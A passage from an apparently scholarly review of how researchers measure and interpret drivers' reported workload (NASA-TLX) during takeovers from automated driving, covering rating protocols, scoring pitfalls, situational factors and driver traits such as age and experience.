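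One rating per block of takeovers is enough if the takeovers in the block do not differ in the factor the researcher is studying. In an experiment reported in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023), drivers completed three laps, each with a different non-driving task. Every lap contained three takeovers, one for each type of request (sound, vibration, or both, always with an icon on the dashboard). The researchers did not ask about workload in this experiment. If they had asked after each lap, they could have compared the non-driving tasks but not the types of request, because each rating would have covered all three types.

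Asking for a single rating at the end of a session loses the most information. When Mosaferchi and colleagues tested their AV-TLX questionnaire in a simulator, students filled in both questionnaires only after all three takeovers, which came with 30, 5 and 60 seconds' warning. By then, at least seven minutes had passed since the takeover with the 5-second warning.

The students' average NASA-TLX rating for temporal demand was 38. If they averaged the three takeovers, that could mean 38 for each one, or 20 for the two with long warnings and 74 for the one with a 5-second warning. Only the second pattern would suggest that short warnings increase time pressure. The rating may also reflect the ten minutes students spent on a puzzle while the car drove itself, or the five minutes they drove by hand.

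Asking for a rating after each takeover would have shown which one felt hardest, but not whether the warning time, the darkness, the fog or practice from earlier takeovers was responsible. The 30-second warning came by day in sunshine, the 5-second warning at night before a crowded tunnel, and the 60-second warning at night in fog. Every student experienced them in that order.

### Ratings that describe a different task

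Even a rating given right after a takeover may not measure the takeover's workload if the question is about something else. The dataset from Meteier and colleagues covers 346 drivers in six simulator experiments, five of them with conditional automation. In one experiment, drivers went through 15 sequences of 90 seconds with an easy memory task, a hard one or none, and rated the mental demand of each sequence from 0 to 20. They also had to take over five times, because of a steep slope, the lane markings, a rock, rain and a deer. After each takeover, the researchers asked instead about the cause of the request and about situation awareness, meaning how well drivers had understood what was happening.

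This timing suited Meteier and colleagues, who wanted to check that the memory tasks differed in difficulty. But the ratings are labelled "nasa_score" in the data, so someone reusing them could easily mistake them for ratings of the takeovers. A comparison of the deer and rain takeovers would then mostly measure differences between memory tasks. The takeovers fell within five of the 15 sequences, so those five ratings may partly reflect the takeover too, but nobody can work out how much.

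The situation awareness answers can't substitute for missing workload ratings, because the two correlated positively, negatively or not at all in the studies that Hart surveyed.

In the last experiment in the dataset, drivers rated mental demand after a ten-minute drive that included a takeover, a memory task and some time spent watching the road. A ten-second takeover takes up less than 2% of that drive, so the ratings are suitable for comparing whole drives but are weak evidence about the takeover.

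### Response format and rounding

Each scale on the original NASA-TLX form is a line with 20 equal intervals (HRI Scale Database, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025), so each interval is worth 5 points out of 100. If a driver marks the line between 50 and 55, scorers may record 50, 52 or 55. A scorer who always rounds up adds about 2.5 points to the average, while rounding to the nearest step adds nothing on average. On a seven-point scale, drivers must round their own ratings, in steps of almost 17 points out of 100.

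Taylor found that response format and rounding both significantly changed the distribution of NASA-TLX ratings. The format could also affect which differences between experimental conditions were statistically significant. *Design Matters* (2025), a three-page conference paper on the same two choices, also suggests that they may introduce bias.

In *Do the Interior Labels of the SMEQ Affect Its Scores?*, the user-research company MeasuringU tested two versions of a mental effort scale that runs from 0 to 150. Changing the labels along the scale shifted the average rating by 14.9 points, about a tenth of the range. The shift was similar for easy and hard tasks, so the labels had little effect on the differences between them. The size of the effect may be different for the NASA-TLX, which has labels only at the two ends. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers who use one form throughout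 can compare their own conditions fairly safely, but that comparing their averages with those from other studies is riskier. Changing the form halfway through a study could create a difference where none exists.

Moving the standard form from paper to a screen seems to change the ratings little. Trujillo had ten pilots and ten non-pilots keep a moving target centred and rate the workload in five formats. Ratings on paper and on an electronic copy did not differ significantly, although a study of 20 people could miss a small difference. Three other electronic versions, which showed one scale at a time in random order to stop people filling in the form by habit, gave different ratings for effort and frustration. People preferred the plain electronic copy, and several liked being able to compare their answers across the scales.

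An on-screen rating form can cause problems if part of it is out of view. In an experiment in which some drivers counted backwards during automation, Meteier and colleagues cut the NASA-TLX scales from 20 points to 10 so that drivers could see each whole scale without scrolling.

### The reversed performance scale

Taylor concluded that the reversed performance scale, on which a low number means a good result, contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

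The driver in the earlier worked example had a raw score of 330 / 6 = 55, including a performance rating of 40. If the driver reads the performance scale backwards and marks 60, or the researcher enters 60 by mistake, the score becomes 350 / 6 = 58.3.

The error can be much larger than 3.3 points because it grows as the performance rating moves away from the middle of the scale. Reversing a rating *p* changes the raw score by (100 − 2*p*) / 6. The score rises by 13.3 points for a driver who handled the takeover very well and should have a rating of 10, and falls by the same amount for one who did badly and should have a 90.

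Reversing the whole column can hide a real effect or change its direction. Suppose drivers rate their performance at 20 with a 7-second time budget and 60 with a 5-second budget, and their ratings on the other scales are the same under both budgets. The raw score should be 6.7 points higher for the 5-second budget, but reversing the column makes it 6.7 points lower.

A researcher who reversed the column can correct it later if the records show what happened. Meteier and colleagues, for example, note that one NASA-TLX item was inverted for the first 29 participants in their backward-counting experiment, so anyone who reuses those answers knows to check that item before averaging. A driver's misreading of the scale is much harder to correct. Low ratings on five scales and a 95 for performance look suspicious, but the driver may have found the takeover easy and still performed badly. Only the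 driver can say which happened, so someone has to ask at the time.

### A protocol for takeover ratings

1. Name the period in the question. For a mandatory takeover, the instruction could read: "Rate only the takeover, from the request until the car was steady in its lane. Leave out what you were doing before." For a discretionary takeover, the period can start when the driver decided to take control.
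2. Ask as soon as that period ends, with the simulator paused or the automation back on, and keep the delay the same for every driver. Ask about workload before situation awareness or trust, so that those questions can't colour the answer. If the study also needs a rating of the non-driving task or the whole drive, make it a separate question.
3. Explain the scales aloud and have drivers rate a practice takeover. Trujillo's non-pilots said they read the printed descriptions only 45% of the time. The practice is also the moment to ask "So you felt you did well?" and catch a misread performance scale. An easy and a hard practice takeover would give drivers common reference points, as Hart suggests, but a driver who has practised a hard takeover will be less surprised by the next one. If surprise matters to the study, describe the hard case in words instead.
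4. Include a few minutes of ordinary manual driving on the same road, and have drivers rate it on the same form. Two drivers may both give a takeover 55, but if one rated the baseline drive 25 and the other 45, the takeover added far more for the first. Report the original ratings as well as the differences.
5. Report the exact wording of the question, the delay before the rating and the number of takeovers each rating covers. Give the rounding rule and any change to the form during the study. State which end of the performance scale means good, as the researchers did in *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period*, a study of designers' workload, where they specified that higher scores meant poorer self-rated performance.

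## Which features of the situation raise reported workload

Experimenters can vary what the car can't handle, how much warning it gives, what the driver was doing beforehand, the traffic, the weather, the road and the form of the request. Workload ratings differ most between non-driving tasks and between weather conditions, by about 10 to 17 points out of 100. Changing the required manoeuvre or the time budget changes the average rating by about 3 to 5 points. The larger differences are harder to interpret because some of those ratings cover periods without a takeover.

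### Sixteen takeovers per driver

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, varied three features in one experiment. They tested 37 drivers aged 22 to 29 in a simulator built from a Volkswagen Polo and obtained valid questionnaires from 35. In each run, the car drove itself at 90 km/h for two minutes while the driver did a mistake-finding task, texted, chatted with the experimenter or monitored the road. A sound then signalled the driver to take over, either 3 or 7 seconds before the hazard. The hazard was an accident that the driver had to steer around in half the runs, and a loss of lane markings, which only required the driver to stay in lane, in the rest.

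Every driver completed all 16 combinations of four tasks, two time budgets and two manoeuvres. After each takeover, they drove manually for a while, parked and filled in the NASA-TLX, which produced 560 ratings. Each scale had 10 grades, and the total score was an average weighted by how each driver ranked the scales. One point on this score equals about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

The table gives the mean ratings, along with pupil size between taking over and passing the hazard. Pupil size is scaled from 0 (the driver's smallest) to 1 (their largest).

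| Condition | Mean workload rating | Mean pupil size |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 4.08 | 0.524 |
| Lane keeping | 3.63 | 0.513 |
| 3-second budget | 4.00 | 0.505 |
| 7-second budget | 3.71 | 0.532 |
| Mistake-finding | 4.39 | 0.510 |
| Chatting | 4.02 | 0.549 |
| Texting | 3.87 | 0.500 |
| Monitoring | about 3.06 | 0.515 |

Zhang and colleagues list a single sequence of takeovers and don't mention varying it between drivers, so practice could have affected the comparisons. However, every task, budget and manoeuvre has the same average position in the sequence (8.5 out of 16). If drivers found each takeover easier than the last by a constant amount, the average differences between tasks, between budgets and between manoeuvres would stay the same.

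The first takeover is a bigger concern. Drivers had the least practice at that point, and they always faced an accident with a 3-second time budget after mistake-finding, which is probably the hardest combination. But without that takeover, the average gap across the other three tasks is still 0.46 between the manoeuvres and 0.26 between the time budgets.

### The manoeuvre

Researchers vary the manoeuvre drivers must perform by changing what the automation can't handle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants rated workload 0.45 higher for obstacle avoidance than for lane keeping, equivalent to 5 points on a 100-point scale. This difference is a little over a quarter of the standard deviation of all the ratings (1.58), and one this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). Obstacle avoidance was rated higher after every non-driving task, with the difference ranging from 0.31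 after monitoring to 0.72 after texting.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a takeover requires more mental effort when drivers must act to avoid an accident than when they consider it unnecessary. But their two manoeuvres differ in danger as well as in steering, so we can't tell from the ratings which difference matters. A researcher could separate the two by comparing a lane change around a crash with an equally sharp lane change towards a motorway exit.

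*When Context Dominates* (2026) compared two dangerous events, a crash and an unexpected pedestrian, and found no reliable difference between them on any of the six NASA-TLX scales. This is weak support for the idea that danger matters more than the exact manoeuvre, because a study can easily miss a difference of 5 points. Ansar and Farooq, who used regression to estimate the effects of their own scenarios, also expect evasive manoeuvres to make cognitive demand more important.

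### The time budget

The shorter time budget raised the average rating by 0.29, or about 3 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in two ways, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. They report a significant rank correlation between time budget and workload (p = 0.049), but no significant difference in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups (p = 0.051).

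With only two time budgets, the two tests check the same thing, and the gap of 0.002 between their p-values has no practical meaning. The size of the effect is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.56. (This assumes about 507 ratings, the number implied by the average ranks in the Mann–Whitney test, not the full 560.) The true effect could therefore be close to zero or larger than that of the manoeuvre. However, ratings were higher with 3 seconds after all four tasks and for both manoeuvres.

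That interval is calculated as if every rating came from a different person. But each driver rated eight takeovers with each budget, so comparing each driver's two averages would probably give a narrower interval.

The total may also understate the rise in time pressure. Temporal demand has a weight of at most a third in the total, so if the shorter time budget raised only that scale, the scale must have risen by at least 0.87 for the total to rise by 0.29.

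Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, analysed the NASA-TLX scales separately. Each of 37 drivers completed 12 takeovers, with time budgets of 4, 8 or 12 seconds, and gave ratings aloud after each one. Only temporal demand differed significantly between time budgets. Drivers rated it higher with 4 seconds than with 12, but the difference may be small, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.61 rating points.

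The design probably weakened the effect. These takeovers had no visible hazard, and a countdown showed how long the automation would continue. Drivers then drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds before giving their ratings, so the takeover was a small part of what they had just experienced. They also left most of the extra time unused, taking over after about 2.7 seconds on average with the 4-second budget and 3.7 seconds with the 12-second one. A real hazard and a rating straight after the manoeuvre would make an effect easier to detect.

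### The non-driving task

Some researchers use everyday tasks such as reading and texting, while others use standardised ones such as the *n*-back task. In the *n*-back task, people watch a sequence of items and press a button when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. Raising *n* makes the task harder without changing what people look at or do with their hands. Everyday tasks are more realistic, but they differ from one another in several ways at once.

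In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the task drivers did before the takeover had by far the largest effect on reported workload. They rated workload 1.33 points higher after mistake-finding than after monitoring the road, a difference of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Monitoring differed significantly from each of the other tasks, but mistake-finding, chatting and texting did not differ significantly from one another.

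Studies that compare two active tasks tend to find little difference in reported workload. Gomaa and colleagues found no significant difference on any scale between searching for a shape on a tablet and reacting to red dots on the simulator's screen. In a second experiment, with 29 drivers, typing city names raised only reported physical demand compared with the same search task.

In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 18 drivers listened to music, watched videos, and read news and summarised it aloud. Each driver made six takeovers, one per task on a motorway and one per task on urban roads, in a varied order. Perceived workload generally rose from music to video to news, and in interviews the drivers named the news task as the most distracting. Because the paper reports the workload ratings only as averages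 in a chart, without statistical test results, and the sample was small, this order is little more than a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study.

In *When Context Dominates*, however, drivers who had been doing an *n*-back task rated mental demand, effort and frustration 1.1 to 1.3 points lower than drivers with no task did, and thought they had performed better. The task may have kept them alert, while drivers with nothing to do became drowsy or bored. Alternatively, the takeover may have seemed easy compared with the memory task. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

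### Ratings taken before the takeover

Müller, Fernandes-Estrela and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of non-driving related tasks on mental workload and take-over times*, tested five activities with 56 people in a simulated city: reading, listening to a radio report, watching a video, texting and monitoring the ride. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX before the takeover request, so their ratings describe the activity alone. They did each activity for seven minutes while the car drove, rated it, and then continued it through a seven-minute reaction test. The takeover came in a final section of about five minutes.

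| Activity | Weighted NASA-TLX | Reaction time in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 52.5 | 455 ms |
| Listening | 50.8 | 347 ms |
| Watching a video | 48.6 | 362 ms |
| Texting | 45.7 | 537 ms |
| Monitoring | 42.2 | 336 ms |
| Reference, car stationary | 23.2 | 268 ms |

All five activities scored well above the reference measurement. Among the activities themselves, only reading and monitoring differed significantly, by 10 points.

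In the reaction test, people pressed a button whenever a small light near their left eye came on, and slower presses indicated a higher load. Texting was the most demanding activity by this measure, but people rated only monitoring as less demanding. Müller and colleagues think people underrated texting because they enjoyed it. The participants were chatting with the study supervisor about things like favourite foods and holidays, and reported little frustration.

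Their explanation fits the frustration ratings, but the reaction test may also exaggerate the load of texting. The button was on the armrest of the driver's door, so people who were typing had to free a hand to press it. A test with spoken responses would show how much of the delay came from moving a hand. Until someone checks this, the safest interpretation is that the questionnaire and the test measured different effects of texting.

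### Why pupil size ranked the conditions differently

Pupils usually widen under mental load. Zhang and colleagues' pupil data matched drivers' workload ratings for the manoeuvre, but not for the time budget or the task before the takeover. Pupils were larger with the 7-second budget, which drivers rated as less demanding. They were also larger after monitoring than after texting or mistake-finding, although monitoring had the lowest workload ratings.

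Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much information drivers process. A driver with 7 seconds has time to study the road and devotes more mental resources to it, while a driver with 3 seconds has to act before taking much in. A monitoring driver is already processing the traffic, a chatting driver has to follow both the road and the conversation, and a texting driver thinks only about the message.

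This is plausible, but they did not separately measure how much of the road drivers took in, so they infer the processing from the same pupil data it is supposed to explain. How they divided the recording offers a simpler explanation for the time-budget result. Their last measurement covers the three seconds after the driver passes the hazard, which is roughly 3 to 6 seconds after the request with the short budget and roughly 7 to 10 seconds after it with the long one. Pupils take a second or so to respond, and they kept widening throughout the takeover, so the longer budget gave them more time to widen.

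Some of the differences also existed before the takeover request. In the lane-keeping runs, pupils were already 0.022 larger in the 7-second condition during the three seconds before the request, when drivers couldn't know how much time they would get. By the end the gap was 0.049, so almost half of it existed before the request.

The differences in pupil size between tasks may also have causes other than mental load. Zhang and colleagues assume that light had no effect because the room lighting was constant, but the text a driver reads differs in brightness from the simulated road. Pupils also narrow when people focus on near objects. Both effects could make pupils smaller during texting or mistake-finding, and pupils were smaller in both tasks before the takeover request.

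A fairer analysis would subtract the pupil size just before each takeover request and compare conditions at the same number of seconds after it. Without this analysis, the pupil data are not a good reason to doubt the workload ratings.

### Traffic and road type

Studies of traffic density can test quite different ranges. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, used 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre on a two-lane motorway. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), traffic moved at 80 km/h with gaps of 2.25, 2.0 or 1.75 seconds between vehicles. At that speed, a 2.25-second gap is 50 metres, or 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane, so the "low" density in the 2026 study is at least as high as the highest density in the 2025 study.

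The position of the traffic also matters. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) compared 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre with none, but kept the driver's own direction empty so that people could always move to the next lane. Oncoming traffic of this kind only gives the driver more to look at, while traffic in the lane they need forces them to find a gap, which is a harder decision. A report of "heavy traffic" should therefore give the number of vehicles, their speed and their lanes.

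In Liang and colleagues' experiment, 57 drivers each made nine takeovers to avoid a crash ahead, one for each combination of the three traffic densities and three levels of *n*-back difficulty. The time budget was always 7 seconds, and the order of the takeovers was balanced across drivers to spread out the effects of practice. After each takeover, drivers said how worried they had been about an accident, how satisfied they were with their performance and how much more or less time they would have liked.

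Denser traffic made drivers more worried and less satisfied, and made them want more time. A harder *n*-back task also raised worry and lowered satisfaction, but by much less, and it did not significantly change how much time drivers wanted. If every takeover counts as a separate observation, traffic density accounts for about 10% of the variation in ranked worry ratings and the *n*-back task for about 2%.

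These figures measure worry rather than workload, so they can't stand in for a NASA-TLX score. The same research group also asked about workload more directly in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). Drivers answered questions, adapted partly from the NASA-TLX and DALI, about the demand of each takeover and their own capability. A related paper, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), divides the demand questions into mental, visual and temporal demand. Asking about demand and capability separately is useful for studying traffic, because dense traffic might raise the demand, lower drivers' confidence or do both.

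Researchers who compare road types usually change the traffic too. In Gomaa and colleagues' time-budget experiment, rural and urban roads both had a 70 km/h limit, but the urban roads had more traffic, narrower lanes, and many more signs and buildings. Drivers rated the urban takeovers higher for mental, physical and temporal demand and for effort, and any of these road differences could be responsible.

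Speed can offset the effect. Gomaa and colleagues classed the rural roads in their second experiment as more complex than the city roads because the speed limit averaged 70 km/h in the country and 30 km/h in the city. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two road types. They also list differences on four separate scales, but those figures match the ones for the comparison of displays in the same experiment, apparently by mistake, so they are not evidence about road type.

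Liu and colleagues report higher average workload on urban roads than on motorways, but again without a statistical test. Their clearest result, an effect of 0.68 standard deviations, is for reaction time rather than workload and comes from the 12 drivers with usable data. In interviews, drivers described urban roads as more complex but said that mistakes on a motorway could have worse consequences. Whether a road is urban is therefore a poor predictor on its own. Speed, traffic and visual clutter are better predictors, and an experimenter can set each separately.

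### Weather and light

The clearest workload ratings for weather come from manual driving rather than takeovers. In *Multimodal sensor-based response mechanisms of drivers under adverse weather conditions*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive through a simulated city in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Each condition lasted six minutes, the order varied, and the traffic was identical in all four. Visibility was 200 to 500 metres in rain and fog and below 500 metres in snow.

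Tian and colleagues found that bad weather raised reported workload by 14 to 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores averaged 34 in clear weather, 48 in rain, 51 in snow and 50 in fog. They were converted from the totals of four 20-point NASA-TLX scales, which left out physical demand and performance. The true effect may be larger, because people filled in the questionnaire only after another three minutes of driving in clear weather.

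The effect on a takeover could be larger or smaller. A driver who has been steering through fog for six minutes has had time to slow down and adjust, whereas one who has been reading has only seconds to do so. Speed also makes a big difference. At 60 km/h, the limit in this experiment, a hazard 7 seconds ahead is 117 metres away, and the driver can see it even in dense fog. At 120 km/h it is 233 metres away, so with 200 metres of visibility the driver has to respond before seeing it.

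There is even less evidence about light. In Mosaferchi and colleagues' AV-TLX experiment, light changed together with the weather and the warning time. A useful experiment would repeat a takeover in daylight and darkness, with the same traffic and time budget.

### The form of the request

Researchers can vary a takeover request's channel (sound, light or touch), location and content, and whether it comes all at once or in stages. For example, the study *When there is no rush to take over* compared a single request with a three-stage one (information, warning and command) at motorway exits. A staged request suits such planned takeovers because the exit is known well in advance.

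Gomaa and colleagues tested whether the position of the takeover request affects workload. In their second experiment, 29 drivers saw the request either on the windscreen in their line of sight (a head-up display) or on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel (a head-down display). Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.43), but drivers rated the head-down display higher for physical demand (by 0.68), temporal demand (0.82) and frustration (0.87). They rated their performance 0.88 better with the head-up display.

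The lack of an overall effect may come from the scoring. Gomaa and colleagues treat a high performance rating as good, the reverse of the original scale. If they averaged the six ratings without reversing the performance rating, better performance ratings for the head-up display would have raised its workload score. The four differences would then favour the head-up display by only 0.25 points overall, instead of 0.54 with the rating reversed. Anyone with the original ratings could check this.

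Drivers also missed 15 requests on the head-down display and only 3 on the head-up display. When a driver didn't respond, the car braked by itself close to the hazard, which could explain some of the frustration. Missed requests are a problem in themselves, and they also make it harder to tell whether the requests drivers do notice are more demanding on one display than on the other. The researcher should report the ratings both with and without the missed requests.

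The type of tactile alert may also affect workload. *Assessing cognitive workload and driver performance* (2025) reports that alerts driven by air pressure reduced mental demand and frustration more than vibrating ones did. It describes the air-pressure alerts as gentler and suggests keeping vibration for urgent situations. A lower workload rating is not always better, because an alert that feels relaxed may fail to convey urgency.

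In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a study of Level 2 driving, the warning sound came from the direction of either the hazard or the free lane. After each drive, participants rated the demand of the warnings on all six scales. This wording suits a designer choosing between sounds, but the ratings don't measure the demand of the whole takeover.

### Separating the takeover from the task before it

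Drivers who have been texting may give a takeover a high workload rating because their eyes, hands and thoughts were elsewhere when the request came, which made the takeover harder. They may also still feel the load of the texting itself and include it in the rating. A car maker may need to give more warning or restrict texting if the takeover is harder, but more warning will not lower the rating if only the earlier load is raising it.

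This leftover load could be large. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, people rated the workload of reading 10 points higher than that of monitoring before any takeover had happened. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the biggest gap between tasks, measured after the takeover, was 15 points. The experiments used different tasks and questionnaires, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but much of the 15-point gap may have existed before the takeover request. Zhang and colleagues also asked drivers how distracting they had found each task. Higher distraction went with higher workload ratings (a correlation of 0.54), as would happen under either explanation.

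Features that drivers discover only when the takeover request comes can't affect their workload before it. In a well-balanced experiment, drivers given 3 seconds to take over carry the same average load from their earlier task as drivers given 7, so any difference in their ratings must come from the takeover or what follows it. The same applies to the form of the request, and to the manoeuvre if the hazard is out of sight until then. The smaller effects of time budget and manoeuvre are therefore easier to attribute to the takeover than the large effect of the non-driving task. The effects of traffic and weather are between these in how easily they can be attributed, since drivers can notice both while the car is still driving itself.

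If an earlier task only adds leftover load, it should raise the workload rating by the same amount whatever manoeuvre follows. Combining tasks with manoeuvres partly tests this. In Zhang and colleagues' data, mistake-finding scored 1.32 above monitoring before both obstacle avoidance and lane keeping. Texting scored 1.02 above monitoring before obstacle avoidance and 0.61 above it before lane keeping, as one would expect if texting made the harder manoeuvre harder still. But each average rests on fewer than about 70 ratings, so the 0.4 difference could easily be chance. Equal gaps don't prove that the load is left over, either, because breaking off a task might add the same load to every takeover.

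A stronger design adds control runs in which the driver hears a signal to put the phone away and look at the road, but the car keeps driving itself. The driver then rates the period after the signal, just as they would rate a takeover. Suppose the ratings in the control runs are 20 after monitoring and 35 after texting, and a takeover after monitoring is rated 45. If texting only leaves some load behind, a takeover after texting should be rated about 60, which is 45 plus the 15-point difference between the control runs. A rating of 70 would suggest that texting made the takeover itself 10 points harder. The two kinds of run should use the same sound and come in random order, so that drivers can't tell in advance which kind they are in. The calculation assumes that the effects of texting and the takeover add up, which is less safe near the top of the scale.

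Control runs could also help explain why drivers gave low workload ratings after the *n*-back task in *When Context Dominates*. If the task keeps drivers alert, they should do well in the takeover and also feel less drowsy in the control runs. If the takeover only seems easy by comparison, they should give the *n*-back task itself a high workload rating. A researcher can collect that rating without interrupting the driver just before the request by adapting the design of Müller and colleagues. They asked about the task partway through the drive, let the driver return to it, and issued the request several minutes later. The design would also need a second questionnaire after the takeover.

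In *Tailoring Takeover Requests in Autonomous Driving to Mental Workload*, Jungbluth, Rekrut and colleagues used brain activity to estimate the same drivers' workload in the five seconds before the takeover request and the five seconds after the takeover. Estimated workload was higher after the takeover in 65% of comparisons. This proportion did not differ significantly between time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds.

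A rise of this kind shows that driving differs from the earlier task, but not that the takeover is responsible. The drivers had also started to move their arms and legs, which disturbs such recordings. Finding out what the takeover adds requires a comparison with a drive that is manual throughout. Gomaa and colleagues included such a drive and found that, of the six NASA-TLX scales, only temporal demand was significantly higher when drivers had just taken over from the automation.

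## Which drivers report more workload: age, driving experience and familiarity with automation

Personal traits are harder to study than features of the situation because researchers can't randomly assign age or driving experience, and the evidence is more limited. The clearest difference in workload ratings is between drivers who are familiar with automation and those who aren't. In one road experiment, Tesla owners rated the workload of driving with Autopilot 23 points lower than that of driving by hand, while people new to automation rated the two about the same. But those drivers were supervising the car, not taking over after doing something else. Studies of age and driving experience have mostly measured how quickly and smoothly people take over, rather than how demanding they find it.

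### How researchers record each trait

Studies of age usually compare young drivers with older ones and leave out the middle of the range. *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control* (Clark and Feng, 2017) compared drivers aged 18 to 35 with drivers aged 62 to 81, and *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared drivers under 35 with drivers over 65. The younger group's average age was 19.9 in the first study and 27.8 in the second. Most of Clark and Feng's younger drivers can therefore have held a licence for only a few years, while many of Peng and colleagues' could have held one for a decade. *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016) labels its youngest group "young/new drivers", which combines age with driving experience.

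Driving experience can mean years since passing the test, distance driven, days driven per week or a person's opinion of their own skill. These measures often give different results. Someone who passed the test 30 years ago and drives 1,000 km a year is experienced by the first measure and close to a novice by the second. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on predicting takeover time, few of the 57 drivers called themselves inexperienced, although the group varied widely in years, distance and frequency of driving.

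The effect of driving experience can depend on how it is measured. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of attention and executive abilities in takeovers, annual mileage was the only measure of experience that predicted whether drivers managed a critical takeover. Neither age nor years since getting a licence had a significant effect.

Familiarity with automation has the widest range of meanings. The table lists the main ones, with what each leaves out.

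| What counts as familiarity | What the driver may still never have done |
|---|---|
| Having heard or read about automated cars | Sat in one |
| Having ridden in one as a passenger | Controlled one |
| Using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead | Let a car steer |
| Using a Level 2 system that also steers | Stopped watching the road |
| Having practised takeovers in a simulator | Faced a real or unexpected one |

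Studies also define familiarity with automation differently. In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) describe a field study by Naujoks and colleagues in which the experienced group were users of adaptive cruise control. Stapel and colleagues excluded such users from their own inexperienced group and required experienced drivers to have used a car that also steers. A driver who had used only adaptive cruise control would therefore count as experienced in the Naujoks study but fit neither group in the Stapel study.

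A single yes-or-no question about familiarity can't distinguish these cases. It is better to ask drivers how many kilometres they have driven with each kind of system and how many takeovers they have made.

### Why age and years of driving are hard to separate

Most people learn to drive at about the same age, so the effects of age and driving experience on workload are hard to separate. In Stapel and colleagues' two groups, the average ages were 43 and 41, and the average years with a licence were 22 and 21. If everyone passed the test at exactly 20, no statistical method could separate the two effects. Only people who learned unusually early or late provide any information about the difference.

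Researchers measure this overlap with the variance inflation factor (VIF). A predictor's VIF is 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of its variation that the other predictors account for. A predictor unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. Liang and colleagues recorded 14 driver traits and found a VIF of 22.67 for age and 24.60 for years of driving. The figure for age means that the other 13 traits together accounted for about 96% of its variation.

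The overlap multiplies the margin of error by the square root of the VIF, which is about 4.8 for age. A study that could otherwise estimate the effect of age to within 5 points could only estimate it to within 24.

Liang and colleagues dropped years of driving from their models. This is reasonable for prediction, but the age effect then also reflects driving experience. Suppose each year of ageing adds 0.3 points to a driver's workload rating and each year of driving subtracts 0.2. Among people who all learned to drive at 20, a model with age alone would estimate a rise of only 0.1 points a year. It would predict a gap of 4 points between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, although ageing by itself would add 12.

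Distance driven is easier to separate from age. The 16 drivers in Stapel and colleagues' study had driven between 3,000 and 75,000 km in the previous year. Researchers studying experience could recruit high- and low-mileage drivers within each age band instead of relying on the few people who learned to drive late.

### Two expectations about older drivers

Older drivers should find takeovers more demanding if workload depends on the gap between demand and capacity, because some mental abilities decline with age. Peng and colleagues tested for this decline with computer tasks that measured executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions. On one of these, the *n*-back task, older people were as fast and accurate as younger ones at the easiest level. They made more errors when they had to remember one item back, and were both slower and less accurate when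 they had to remember two items back.

If the same pattern holds for takeovers, workload ratings should differ by age on a complicated road but not much on a quiet one. Researchers who test only one easy takeover could therefore miss the effect of age.

The opposite expectation is that older drivers compensate. They may brake instead of swerving, leave more distance, look up from a book more often or choose a less absorbing activity. Each of these lowers the demand, so an older driver with less capacity could have as much to spare as a younger one. A report published by VDA, the German car industry association, describes such strategies but says they could also impair takeovers. It also says that older people fear being at the mercy of the system and want to be able to monitor it. Someone who monitors the road throughout will be better prepared for a takeover request, but may be more tired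 when it comes.

Experiments differ in how much they let drivers compensate. Clark and Feng let drivers choose what to do during automation. Clark reports in *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation*, a 2016 thesis on the experiment, that younger drivers mostly used an electronic device and older drivers tended to talk. Peng and colleagues gave everyone the same task and only 4 seconds' warning, so drivers could compensate only in how they carried out the manoeuvre.

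Letting drivers choose their own activity during automated driving shows how the age groups would differ in everyday use, including any difference due to the activities they choose, whereas giving everyone the same task shows how the groups differ when everything else is equal. If older drivers reported lower workload in a free-choice study, the reason could be that more of them chose to talk, which leaves the eyes and hands free.

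### Younger and older drivers in takeovers

The review by Liang and colleagues gives figures from two experiments that reached opposite conclusions about age and takeover time. Körber and colleagues (2016) tested younger and older drivers at three traffic densities, with and without a phone conversation. Older drivers were faster on average in five of the six combinations. Overall, they averaged 3.11 seconds and younger drivers 3.26, but the difference was not significant. Traffic density had a much larger effect. When drivers had no other task, both groups took about a second longer at the highest density than at the lowest.

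In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) in which drivers were reading before the takeover request, older drivers took 4.33 seconds on average and younger drivers 3.61. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' times overlapped a great deal. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, with 76 drivers, also reports that older people took longer to respond and decide, though 20 seconds was enough for drivers to take over.

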